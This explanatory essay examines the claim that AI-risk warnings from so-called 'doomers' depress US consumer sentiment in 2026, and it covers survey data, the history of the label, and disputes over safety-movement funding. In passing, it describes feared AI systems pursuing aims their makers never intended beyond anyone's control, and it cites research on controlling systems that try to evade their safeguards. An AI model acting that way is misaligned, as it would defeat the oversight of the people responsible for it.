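# The "doomer" label and the claim that AI warnings make people gloomy about the economy

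## The claim and what would have to be true for it to hold

In 2026 American companies invested heavily in artificial intelligence and unemployment stayed moderate, yet households reported feeling gloomy about the economy. The University of Michigan's Index of Consumer Sentiment, a monthly survey measure, fell to 44.8 in May, the lowest reading since data collection began in 1952 (Dawn, *US consumer confidence fell even further than estimated in May*, 2026). Its average over the last twenty years is 78 (The Fiscal Times, *Consumer Sentiment Crashes to Record Low as Gas Prices Soar*, 2026). Unemployment in May was 4.3% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *The Employment Situation*, 2026).

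*The AI Buildout and the Economy* (2026), by the Federal Reserve economists Soto, Thieu and Allen, described an investment boom that was still under way in July. They estimated that AI spending supplied about 0.73 of a percentage point of the first quarter's 2.1% annual growth rate, or roughly a third (Axios, *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP*, 2026). Growth has since picked up, to 4.3% in the third quarter on the revised estimate (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). The Michigan index has recovered too, though only to 55.7 in early December (Reuters, *US consumer sentiment improves further in early December*, 2026).

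Some technology investors, officials and economists blame part of the public's gloom about the economy on warnings about AI. Critics often call the people who issue these warnings "doomers".

A boom and a bad mood in the same year do not show that warnings about AI caused the mood. In *Why Aren't We Partying Like It's 1999?* (2025), the economist Paul Krugman offered three explanations for the same pattern: anxiety about AI, a bleak political climate, and a labour market weaker than the headline figures suggest, in which few people lose jobs but few find new ones. Even if people are anxious about AI, it takes several more steps to conclude that those who warn about it are hurting the economy, and each step is a factual claim that could be false.

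### What the warnings are about

AI safety advocates publicly try to persuade people or governments that advanced AI could cause catastrophic harm and needs limits or safeguards. Their main worry is systems that would outdo people at most kinds of thinking. Developers train such systems on data instead of writing out their behaviour rule by rule, so advocates fear that a very capable one could pursue aims its makers never intended, and that nobody could stop it. Some worry more about human misuse, such as a small group using AI to design a biological weapon. Advocates' proposals range from compulsory safety tests to an international halt on building more powerful systems.

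Several kinds of organisations and individuals do this work. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, in Berkeley, California, began with technical research and now argues publicly for a halt. The Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute are nonprofits that combine research or grants with open letters and policy work. PauseAI organises volunteers and street demonstrations. Prominent scientists, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, speak as individuals. AI companies are harder to classify because their leaders have warned about the technology while continuing to build it. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

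That statement is an extinction warning, meaning a warning that AI could kill humanity or permanently disempower it, leaving people alive but unable to decide their own future. A job-loss warning is a forecast that AI will put many people out of work. An AI bubble warning is a claim that investors have paid too much for AI companies and data centres, and that a crash will follow when they notice. The economist Dean Baker (2026) gave such a warning in October in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report*, writing that growth driven by AI leaves the economy exposed to the bubble's collapse.

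These warnings rest on different and partly conflicting assumptions about the technology. Someone who predicts a crash usually thinks AI will earn less than investors hope. Someone who predicts mass unemployment thinks it will work well enough to replace staff, and someone who predicts extinction thinks it will become more capable than people. A person convinced that AI is overpriced hype therefore has some reason to doubt the other two warnings, although a crash wouldn't rule them out, since the internet survived the crash of 2000. In a single essay, Krugman sets aside the question of superintelligences that kill everyone, takes seriously the loss of large categories of jobs, doubts that mass unemployment will follow, and guesses that the boom will end in a painful bust.

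Public debate rarely separates fears about jobs from fears about extinction, and advocates are partly responsible. When the Future of Life Institute called in March 2023 for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, its open letter asked within a few lines whether people should automate away all the jobs and whether they should develop minds that might replace them. A reader could finish it worried about work, survival, or both. Survey results invite a similar confusion. In November 2026, Joanne Hsu, who directs the Michigan survey, described "growing anxiety over a possible AI bubble" in comments that respondents volunteered (Ehsan, 2026, *Consumers Are Now Worried About an AI Bubble, Michigan Survey Says*). The survey gave no percentage for this finding, and fear of a crash in share prices is not evidence that households have absorbed a warning about extinction.

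### Consumer sentiment and the "vibecession"

Consumer sentiment is how households say they feel about their own finances and the wider economy. The Michigan index, the best-known American measure, has one part for current conditions and another for expectations. AI warnings are about the future, so if they make people gloomier, the effect ought to show first in expectations. The two parts can move in opposite directions. In September 2026 current conditions stood at 50.9 and expectations at 46.3, according to the Surveys of Consumers' *Preliminary Results for October 2026* (2026). By the final October reading, which Ehsan gives, current conditions had dropped to 46.7 while expectations had risen to 48.8.

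Politics affects sentiment, which is neither a forecast nor a neutral reading of the economy. *Preliminary UMich Sentiment Upside Surprise* (2026), by the economist Menzie Chinn in Econbrowser, shows that after the November midterm elections, the expectations of Republicans moved in the opposite direction from those of Democrats and independents. Chinn also compares the Michigan index with rival measures from Gallup and the Conference Board, a business research group. Sentiment remained fairly low in December even after he corrected for bias in the Michigan survey, so the survey's method probably doesn't explain the weakness.

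The usual word for a mismatch between mood and economic data is "vibecession", which comes from the writer Kyla Scanlon. In *The Vibecession*, she defined it in 2022 as a temporary decline in "vibes" while economic data are "relatively okayish". Economists often describe the same contrast as one between soft data, meaning what people tell surveys, and hard data such as employment, incomes and output. In a comment in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On Vibecession*, Scanlon dates the start of the vibecession to 2022, when sentiment and data diverged. In April 2025 she told Fortune (2025) that the gloom at that time was not another vibecession, because the underlying data were also showing strain.

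Whether 2026 qualifies depends on which hard data one uses. Growth of 4.3% and low unemployment suggest that it does. But Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that hourly wages had risen 3% over a year in which prices rose about 3.7%, so an average hour's pay bought less than a year earlier. Unemployment had fallen partly because people had left the labour force. The AI boom may also benefit most households less than its size suggests. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, and the Fed economists estimate that, after subtracting imports, AI investment added only 0.14 of a percentage point to growth in the last quarter of 2025.

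The claim that AI warnings make people gloomy about the economy is appealing largely because people think the economy is fine, so something else must be causing the gloom. To the extent that the economy is not fine for survey respondents, there is less unexplained gloom for AI warnings to account for. Warnings could still make a bad mood worse, but the mismatch between the economy and people's mood would no longer be evidence that they had.

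### The chain of causes

Suppose that a warning about AI does damage the public mood. For that to happen, a series of things must each be true:

1. Someone issues a warning about AI.
2. It reaches a large number of people.
3. They believe it, at least in part.
4. Because they believe it, they expect a worse economy or worse finances for themselves.
5. That expectation lowers the answers they give in sentiment surveys.
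6. Perhaps they also spend less.

The word "perhaps" separates two versions of the claim. If critics say only that warnings spoil how people see the economy, the chain can stop at the fifth link. If they say that warnings harm the economy itself, they need the sixth as well. Scanlon's 2022 essay describes how that last link might work. Experience shapes expectations, expectations colour how people read the news, the resulting feelings add up across millions of households, and people who feel bad may cut back. Since consumer spending makes up so much of the economy, a fear of recession could help to bring one on, which makes it a self-fulfilling prophecy. (A separate complaint, that warnings lead to regulation and regulation slows investment, runs through legislators and needs no change in household mood at all.)

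Any one of these links can fail while the others hold. A warning can circulate among researchers and senators without reaching most households. People can hear it and dismiss it. They can believe it and draw no economic conclusion. For example, someone may think that AI could end humanity within twenty years and still expect a pay rise next spring. They can also draw the economic conclusion but answer the survey the same way, because they are thinking about a more immediate concern. In May, nearly 40% of the people interviewed mentioned gas prices when asked about their finances, according to Michigan Public's *Consumer confidence reaches all-time low amid rising gas prices, UM study finds* (2026).

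People can feel gloomy about the economy and keep spending. Ma (2025), in *Bad ‘vibes’ may be having a bigger impact on the economy now*, recalled that consumers kept spending through the earlier vibecession, when the job market was strong, but also quoted economists who thought people now had less protection from savings and easy job changes. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that consumer spending grew at an annual rate of 3.8% in the third quarter of 2026, even though the Michigan index was only 51.7 in August and 48.1 in September. That does not prove the last link false, since spending might have grown faster still in a better mood. Baker says consumption is strong because share prices have risen, which would let wealthy households keep total spending up while others cut back.

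Each step in this chain also reduces the number of people affected. Suppose, for illustration, that a warning reaches half of all adults, a third of those believe it, and a third of the believers come to expect a worse economy as a result. The warning has then changed the outlook of one adult in eighteen, and some of those people will have been gloomy already. The real fractions may be much higher or lower, and people who only half believe a warning may still react to it a little, but a loud public argument about AI can have only a small effect on the national mood.

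A poll showing that people who worry about AI are also gloomy about the economy would not establish that AI warnings made them gloomy. People can come to fear AI without anyone warning them. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) cites an August survey of young adults in which more than a quarter said that they had lost a job to AI or knew someone who had. If such people are gloomy, their own experience is a more obvious cause than an open letter. People who already feel insecure may also find AI warnings easier to believe. An experiment that shows a warning to a randomly chosen group, and then compares its expectations with everyone else's, has a better chance of separating these possibilities.

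The results of such an experiment apply only to the kind of warning its participants read. If a job-loss forecast made readers expect higher unemployment, that would be no great surprise, because the forecast is itself a claim about the economy. An extinction warning makes no claim about next year's wages or prices, and a reader might even infer from it that AI will bring very fast growth before anything goes wrong. Proof that job-loss warnings make people gloomy about the economy would therefore not show that extinction warnings do, and a critic who wants to blame AI safety groups has to show that the chain holds for what those groups actually tell people. Likewise, a finding that extinction warnings leave economic expectations unchanged would not show that forecasts of mass unemployment have no effect.

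Evidence for every step from warning to gloom would not show that the warning was mistaken. An accurate forecast of layoffs would also make the people who believed it gloomy, and they would be wise to save.

### Disliking AI and expecting a bad economy

Much of the evidence people offer for the claim shows that Americans dislike AI, which is different from being gloomy about the economy. A nurse, for example, might think chatbots are ruining her son's schoolwork, distrust technology companies with her medical records, and be willing to vote to keep a data centre out of her county. She might still expect a good year because her hospital is short of staff and her mortgage is nearly paid off. She would count as negative in a poll about AI and positive in a survey of consumer sentiment. Her brother, who likes his chatbot but cannot afford to fill his truck, would count as positive in the poll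 and negative in the survey.

Polls suggest that other people hold views like the nurse's. Pew Research Center (2026) found that majorities think AI is advancing too quickly and that it will put their personal information at risk. A person can hold either view without having an opinion about growth or wages. The index that Berkowitz reports comes from an online poll of more than 7,300 adults in October. It combines six questions about AI's effects on quality of life, society, jobs and growth, and about support for AI development and for new data centres. The overall score was 41.8 on a scale from 0 to 100, which is more negative than positive. But on whether AI will speed up economic growth, positive answers exceeded negative ones by 10 percentage points.

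Negative answers exceeded positive ones by 30.4 points on whether AI will create more jobs, and on this question dislike of AI can overlap with gloom about the economy. Someone who expects national output to rise but their own occupation to disappear has a reason to give bleak answers about their personal finances. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported for Gallup that 27% of American workers in September worried that technology could make their job obsolete, seven points more than a year earlier. Brown and Rothschild (2026), in *Concern about finding a job is spiking*, suggested that such fears may already be shaking Americans' confidence even if AI is not yet taking their jobs. That fits with the July finding by Soto and colleagues that AI's effects on employment were still concentrated in a few parts of the labour market. This evidence makes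 the job-loss version of the claim the most plausible, but it doesn't show whether workers' fear came from a forecast, their employer, or watching what the software can do.

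## How "doomer" came to be used for people who warn about AI

The word "doomer" is older than the dispute about AI. In the 2000s, people on internet forums discussed peak oil, the point when world oil production would begin to fall permanently. Some expected shortages to bring society down and called themselves doomers. Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who accepted the name, urged readers of his website to adapt their homes for the collapse and to consider not having children. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew a cartoon Doomer, a man in his twenties who had stopped trying. In 2019, Jonathan Franzen argued in The New Yorker that people should stop pretending they could avert a climate catastrophe, and commentary on his essay brought the word to a wider audience.

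Doomers of that kind had often given up on preventing the disaster, even if they prepared to survive it. The climate scientist Michael Mann criticised "doomist" writing because he thought it would lead to inaction. By contrast, most of the people whom critics call AI doomers want governments to act, while many of the critics want governments to do less.

Part of the vocabulary came from people who worry about AI, some of whom had used "p(doom)" since at least 2009 for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. In 2023, after OpenAI released ChatGPT the previous November, both the worry and the label spread beyond specialists. After the Future of Life Institute's open letter that March, Techdirt's *The AI Doomers' Playbook* accused its targets of having "no evidence and no nuance". The Atlantic published "AI Doomerism is a Decoy" in June, and in November a TechCrunch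 headline put "doomers" beside "decels", people who want to slow AI down. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023), which cites both articles, objects in its title to sorting people into two camps. But the two camps already had names, and Salon (2024) contrasted doomers with accelerationists, who expect advanced AI to bring a utopia and see regulation as a delay.

Officials began using the word in August 2025, when David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". According to *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate* (Lichtenberg, 2025), Sacks attributed to doomers the prediction that one model would rapidly improve itself and leave every rival behind. Instead, he wrote, leading models were performing about equally well and companies kept overtaking one another. He added that freely available models offered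 most of the capability at a fraction of the cost, start-ups were finding specialised uses for general models, and people still had to set the models' goals and check their work. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, similarly called the notion of imminent artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever humans can, "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong", according to *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a journalist's account of interviews for MIT Technology Review.

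Close competition in 2025 was evidence against a forecast that one company would soon pull far ahead of the rest. It had much less bearing on whether several competing companies could build something none of them controlled. In the same post, Sacks also dismissed "apocalyptic predictions of job loss," so readers could take a single rebuttal to cover warnings about both employment and survival.

### What the word does in an argument

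People use "doomer" for someone who thinks an AI catastrophe is likely enough to be worth guarding against, someone who thinks it will probably happen, and occasionally someone who thinks nothing can prevent it. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety expresses the mildest of these views. Its signatories agreed that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. The sentence gives no probability or date and doesn't call for a halt to AI development, so someone who put the risk at 2% could sign it.

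The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) goes much further. Nate Soares of MIRI said in *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) that "we've run out of time" to install adequate safeguards. In 2023, MIRI's co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an end to all large training runs and for a willingness to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. Techdirt's *2023*, by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes that demand as an example of extreme rhetoric. A person could sign the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement and also agree with Weiss-Blatt that calling for airstrikes is extreme.

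Published estimates of the risk vary just as widely. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2024), and added that otherwise things would go "really, really great". Fortune (2026) gives Geoffrey Hinton's odds of catastrophe as 10% to 20%. Yet *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports that Hinton said in 2024 that his personal estimate was above 50%. When a forum writer asked people at a party what "doomer" meant, some required a probability of about 80%, while others included anyone seriously worried, even at 5%.

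Rob Bensinger has suggested replacing "doomer" with four probability bands. People below 2% would be "AGI risk fractionalists", those from 2% to 20% "AGI-wary", those from 20% to 80% "AGI-alarmed" and those above 80% "AGI-grim". Hinton would be AGI-wary by one of his figures and AGI-alarmed by the other. The bands still leave out people's policy views, which don't follow directly from a probability. Someone at 5% might favour a pause because the stakes are so high, while someone at 90% might think a pause impossible to enforce.

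A critic who shows that extinction is far from certain has, at most, answered Soares and Yudkowsky, not someone who thinks a one-in-twenty risk deserves attention. Calling them all "doomers" makes it easy to think the critic has answered both positions. Advocates can exploit the same confusion by citing eminent people who signed a mild statement as if they had endorsed a much stronger one.

The label can also turn a belief into an identity. People should be able to revise their estimate of the risk as the evidence changes, without embarrassment. But once they sort themselves into doomers and non-doomers, changing their minds can look like desertion to their friends, so they may keep quiet or find reasons not to change. Opponents of the word on the forums admit that people who fear AI also put this pressure on one another. Some people who share the fear refuse the group's labels. A commenter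 in *Stop talking about p(doom)* rejects the name "effective altruist", used by a charitable movement with many members who worry about AI, but wants to slow the development of AGI "before it kills us all".

Attacking someone's character or motives is often easier than answering what they said. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of arguments about AI risk, recorded one speaker who traced the discussion of extinction to male status anxiety and another who compared talk of doom to a new religion. Two more attributed the fear to fiction and culture. Four speakers are too few to show how common such explanations are. Any of these explanations might be true of some worried people, but those people could still be right about AI. Motives matter more to readers who can't assess the technical case and must decide whom to trust, but even then they are a reason to look for independent evidence.

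Critics of AI warnings are given a dismissive label too. Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, published in The Nation, called them "deniers", which presents disagreement as a refusal to face facts. The psychologist Steven Pinker called effective altruism "cultish" in 2023. According to the blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Pinker later denied making personal attacks and said he had mostly offered arguments. Alexander went on to call Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, then distinguished AI safety from AI doom. That distinction is more useful than the word "doomer" alone because it lets a critic reject predictions of extinction without rejecting work to make AI systems safer.

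### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In November 2025 Sacks extended the argument about motives from individuals to their funders. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), an article in Fortune, describes a post on X in which Sacks argued that Americans' distrust of AI was manufactured. He blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex", a network of organisations that drew money from a few wealthy effective altruists, among them Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX. Sacks claimed that "propaganda money" from Moskovitz's grantmaking organisation, Open Philanthropy, had paid for a worldwide publicity campaign about "Godlike" AI. As evidence he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, compared with 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

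Roytburg credits the phrase "doomer industrial complex" to Sacks. It echoes "military-industrial complex", which President Eisenhower used in 1961 for the shared interests of the armed forces and arms manufacturers, and so implies that somebody profits from the fear. The research was done by Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction from AI and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Bankman-Fried, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and the Ethereum creator Vitalik Buterin. Others soon used the phrase without mentioning Sacks. The start-up newsletter TWiST Ticker, for example, titled its summary of a Washington Post investigation *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*.

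A month before this charge, Sacks and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had separately alleged that some safety advocates were serving themselves or billionaires behind the scenes. Zeff (2025), in *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*, reported that the safety groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics.

Much of what Weiss-Blatt found about funding is well documented. In December 2023 she used grant databases and the funders' own websites to count half a billion dollars from effective altruist organisations since 2014, mainly from Open Philanthropy. She left out spending on more immediate concerns such as privacy and the labour market. She also found that Open Philanthropy had supplied over 90% of the Center for AI Safety's funds, and that Elon Musk had supplied nearly 90% of the Future of Life Institute's.

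The figure of more than $1 billion came later. In a post preserved in *Test Information Space*, a collection of saved links, Weiss-Blatt explained that two totals, $500 million and $883 million, had omitted $665 million belonging to the Future of Life Institute. Adding it raised them to about $1.1 billion and $1.5 billion. More than half of the lower total therefore comes from one institute, which hasn't necessarily spent the money it received on persuading anyone.

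The funders' own figures suggest that a total of over $1 billion for AI safety across a decade is the right order of magnitude. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) put Open Philanthropy's grants for AI safety research at $336 million. Open Philanthropy, which has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, acknowledged that it and its main partner provided "a concentrated share" of the field's philanthropic funding. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) also estimated that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about twenty times what they gave to AI safety in 2024. That implies roughly $450 million to $750 million for AI safety in 2024 alone.

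"Propaganda" is a poor description of much of what the money bought. Coefficient Giving says it has funded tests of whether AI models can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, public data on the computing power behind new models, and research at Redwood Research on controlling systems that try to evade their safeguards. It has also paid for scholarships and for courses that trained more than 4,500 people. Coefficient Giving chose these examples itself, and a funder will pick respectable ones. According to the Washington Examiner, Open Philanthropy is also the largest donor to the Tarbell Center, whose fellowship places journalists who cover AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reported that some safety groups now pay for online videos.

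Public persuasion may still be a small part of the effort. lukeprog, an Open Philanthropy grantmaker, wrote in *lukeprog's quick takes* that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people working behind the scenes for years. That is an insider's opinion, and some critics dislike this kind of behind-the-scenes influence. But quiet work on export controls or safety standards is unlikely to have made millions of Americans distrust AI.

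Shared funding doesn't prove that the groups take orders from anyone. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement "a top down one", but Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that it was "more fragmented and less sinister" than that. Weiss-Blatt's own map includes university laboratories and blogs as well as campaign groups. Still, an organisation that gets nine-tenths of its money from one donor has good reason not to annoy that donor, even if it never receives instructions. Coefficient Giving says many of its leading grantees want to get most of their money elsewhere.

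Sacks's comparison with China is the weakest part of the charge. China and the United States differ in politics, press and recent economic growth, so a gap between them in one poll can't isolate the effect of American philanthropy. After weeks of interviews in China, the journalist Jasmine Sun attributed the country's embrace of AI to pragmatism about a technology people there see as inevitable. To support his claim, Sacks would need evidence that Americans who encountered the funded messages became more distrustful than similar people who didn't.

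The donors and the public also worry about different things. Adelstein said that people mostly fear cheating, bias and job loss. The Inquirer reported that the Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. Weiss-Blatt's own newsletter, in a summary carried by Reletter's *AI PANIC*, described years of extinction narratives that "failed to resonate with the public" and a later shift in the movement's messages. She could reply that the newer messages have worked better, but by her own account the older ones can hardly have created the distrust.

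The donors' financial interests are more complicated than the phrase "Doomer Industrial Complex" implies. Moskovitz and Tallinn were early investors in Anthropic, so they stand to gain if AI succeeds. TNW, a technology news site, argues that AI safety philanthropy now depends heavily on wealth from the few AI companies whose products it is meant to make safer. Critics can reasonably ask whether such donors favour rules that would suit Anthropic, but it is harder to argue that they want the public to turn against AI altogether, since that would threaten their fortunes.

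The people making the accusation are also well funded. Political action committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump have called the AI safety community "doomers" and accused it of impeding American progress, according to the Inquirer. In September 2026, after a researcher's resignation post drew more than 100 million views, new attacks on safety groups spread online. Johnston (2026) argued in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* that industry insiders and political groups were promoting the attacks, but conceded that many safety groups are well funded and deserve scrutiny. Neither side's funding shows whether AI is dangerous and, as Adelstein put it, the fact that some wealthy people take a risk seriously "isn't an argument against it".

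### Whether to use the word

Defenders of the word "doomer" note that it is short and that most people who follow the subject understand roughly whom it means. It also isn't always an insult. Some people who work on AI risk in Berkeley, California, including some at Open Philanthropy, have used it among themselves as a neutral name for a group of views. One forum writer described those views as the beliefs that catastrophe has a high probability, that AI would have little effect on the world until shortly before it became dangerous, and that the most powerful systems would pursue their goals very rationally.

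There is no generally accepted substitute for "doomer". "AI safety" now covers work on ordinary software faults and biased decisions as well as extinction. Yudkowsky promoted "AI notkilleveryoneism", but few people adopted it. "AI pessimist" would include critics such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, who think the technology does a good deal of harm but reject the predictions of extinction. One defender of "doomer" complained of having to choose between an inaccurate name and a rude one, and preferred the latter. This writer argued that a movement that spends millions of dollars on a political programme can't expect its opponents to have no name for it, and should agree on a better one if it dislikes "doomer".

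The main objection to "doomer" is that people seldom call themselves that and often hear it as mockery. One opponent of the word preferred to spell out the belief, as in "people who think AI is worth worrying about", and suggested that the extra length might be an advantage because it discourages talking about people instead of ideas and evidence. One sceptic answered that social media makes people tribal whatever words they use, so dropping "doomer" would change very little. That may be true of arguments on X, but the longer descriptions are still better for testing whether "doomers" make people gloomy about the economy, because the test requires knowing which people, and which of their warnings, the word includes.

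### Its cost in Silicon Valley, and how its targets responded

Sun, who has spent much of her time among AI researchers in San Francisco, told the interviewer Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that "doomer" had become the lowest-status label in Silicon Valley. She said it suggested a passive, fearful person who would have stopped the Industrial Revolution, in a place where many people believe that only technology has ever made the world richer. Founders could instead gain status by sounding reckless. The start-up Mechanize talks of automating all human labour, and another, Cluely, has used the slogan "Cheat on everything".

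Sun worries most about recruitment, because she thinks the stigma steers some young researchers away from safety work. Their career choices matter a great deal because so few people can build the most advanced systems. In Washington, she said, the word had served as "an extremely effective insult". Her evidence comes from conversations, many of them off the record, and she gives no count of people who changed their plans. She sees less of a problem in technical safety research, partly because pioneers such as Hinton have given it prestige.

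*The Doomers Feel Undeterred* draws on interviews with 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, held after Sacks and Krishnan had declared them wrong. The article notes that many people whom others call doomers would rather describe themselves as AI safety advocates. It reports that the interviewees were still committed to their cause. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year before. The researcher Jeffrey Ladish responded to this change with "Thank God we have more time". Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, called the two officials' posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

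Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a more substantial reply, saying that the case for concern "isn't about imminence". That is a fair description of his own argument, but some of his allies had relied heavily on imminence. *AI 2027* described a scenario in which systems become all-powerful by 2027, and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said in 2025 that people might be two years from something they could lose control over. Officials could reasonably hold them to those dates. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, made a case for concern that didn't depend on a date that close. If AGI were possible at any time in the next 30 years, she said, a lot of people should already be working on it.

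## Who says AI warnings cause economic gloom, and how others answer

People who object to AI warnings usually claim that the warnings turn the public against AI, make people gloomy about the economy, or slow the economy itself. Technology investors and executives mostly make the first claim, and some make the third, arguing that fear leads to regulation. The most direct argument in 2026 that fear of AI was depressing consumers came from Robert Shiller, an academic economist who doesn't speak for the industry.

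### Complaints about AI's reputation

In March 2026 David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, said on the All-In podcast that the heads of AI companies were "scaring the bejeezus out of the public". Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* lists the remarks that provoked him. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned that AI could eliminate huge numbers of white-collar jobs. Alex Karp, who runs the software company Palantir, had predicted on CNBC that AI would reduce the economic and political power of highly educated voters, many of them women and most of them Democrats. Sacks objected that such talk was giving AI a bad name, and his "Doomer Industrial Complex" charge was also about distrust of AI.

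Chamath Palihapitiya, an investor who co-hosts the podcast, also blamed the industry. According to Lobstercast's *Trump Accounts dominate as Gerstner touts a July 4 launch* (2026), a summary of the episode, he accused some AI leaders of trying out frightening messages to see which would raise money and influence regulation. He thought companies that advertised both mass automation and a risk to civilisation shouldn't act surprised when people grew suspicious. The summary appears to attribute Karp's remarks to Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, so it is unreliable about who said what. But Shortform (2026) also reports that Palihapitiya criticised the industry's hype and fundraising and asked for more openness about what AI can't yet do.

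His complaint, like Sacks's, is about AI's image. Brad Gerstner, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic and a guest on the same episode, agreed that the industry had communicated badly. But according to Lobstercast, he blamed the price of oil for falling confidence among consumers and businesses.

Jensen Huang runs Nvidia, whose chips power much of the AI boom. In July he told Mike Allen of Axios that the warnings had served their purpose and that some AI leaders were now frightening Americans with predictions of mass unemployment, according to The News International's *Huang says AI warnings are 'scaring' the public* (2026). By September he was questioning their motives and calling predictions of an AI catastrophe by 2030 "irresponsible", according to Hong's *'They must be doing it for ulterior reasons'* (2026). He still accepted that safety concerns were legitimate and wanted AI companies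 to have more engineers work on safety.

A few days later Huang came closer to describing an economic harm. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that he told the interviewer Ezra Klein that predictions of doom "are hurtful" because they could scare young people out of going to college. A generation that skipped college might well earn less, but that would be a loss of skills over many years and has little to do with how households feel about the economy now. Huang also presented it as a possibility, not something he had observed. His answer changed the subject slightly, too. Klein had asked about Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, but Huang talked about students avoiding college because they expect AI to take the jobs they would train for.

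### Laws, growth and the "AI race"

Sacks came closer to an economic argument at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, where he called AI pessimism a "self-inflicted injury", according to *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026). He objected to Senator Bernie Sanders's call for a moratorium on building data centres and worried that 1,200 different state laws would hold American companies back. Huang has said, according to Axios, that Americans' lower trust in AI is contributing to an innovation gap in China's favour. In both arguments the damage comes from laws or slow adoption, and it could happen even if households felt cheerful about their finances.

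In May, after leaving his White House job, Sacks wrote that "stopping progress in AI would be equivalent to halting the U.S. economy". He said AI had supplied 75% of first-quarter growth. Bove (2026), in *Trump’s former AI czar says the quiet part out loud*, got a similar share by adding up all business investment in information-processing equipment, software, and research and development. Much of that spending would have happened without AI. The Federal Reserve economists who tried to isolate the AI part put it at about a third of growth.

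Sacks's May statement is about what would happen if AI development stopped. A warning could stop development only if legislators or investors acted on it, and many of the measures that safety advocates propose, such as compulsory testing, would leave most of the investment in place. His argument does count against the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others who want a halt. But it isn't about household mood, and in the same post he treated people's opinion of AI as separate from their opinion of growth: "Polls may show that AI is not popular, but economic growth is."

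In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Matthew Yglesias (2026) argues that the cost of slowing down is smaller than such arguments suggest, because the people and materials now going into AI would not otherwise sit idle. This argument is more convincing over several years than over several months. An electrician can leave a data centre and wire a hospital, but a half-built data centre has few other uses, and a sudden stop would also hurt shareholders in the companies building it.

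When Marc Andreessen spoke at the San Francisco Fed in November 2026, he blamed weak growth on regulations and limited competition rather than on AI warnings. Andreessen wrote a manifesto in 2023 in favour of accelerating technology, and he co-leads a task force that advises the Federal Reserve on productivity and jobs. Brown (2026), in *Tech leaders tell Fed chairman Warsh how AI could transform the economy*, reported his prediction that "both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed" by AI's economic effects. He expects these barriers to slow change in health care, education and housing, and he said the economy might simply go on stagnating. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'Both utopians and the doomers are going to be disappointed'*, gave some of his examples: a machine can't earn a medical degree, prescribe drugs or join the bar. Those rules are far older than the dispute over AI,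 so warnings can't have created them.

Warnings might still produce new rules of the same kind. Earlier in the year New York had considered restricting AI systems that give medical or legal advice. According to Lobstercast, Sacks argued that fear of AI made it easier for professional lobbies and legislators to suppress such tools, even though they could help people who can't afford a lawyer. Of the ways these investors said fear could reduce output, this is the most plausible. But according to Shortform, Sacks also suspected that professional associations were spreading some of that fear to protect their members, which is different from warning about extinction.

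### Gloom among investors

Other statements about a bad mood refer to investors, not to the households that answer the Michigan survey. David Cahn, who invests in young technology companies, wrote at the end of November that "the vibes have never been worse". In *Hope Amidst the AI Carnage*, Cahn (2026) blamed falling AI share prices on unsustainable spending, though he thought the technology itself was improving fast. The market strategist Ed Yardeni said the AI story had turned from a productivity boom into "an existential threat to our way of life". In comments quoted by Finviz, he inferred from this that bullish sentiment must be dropping, which he considered good news.

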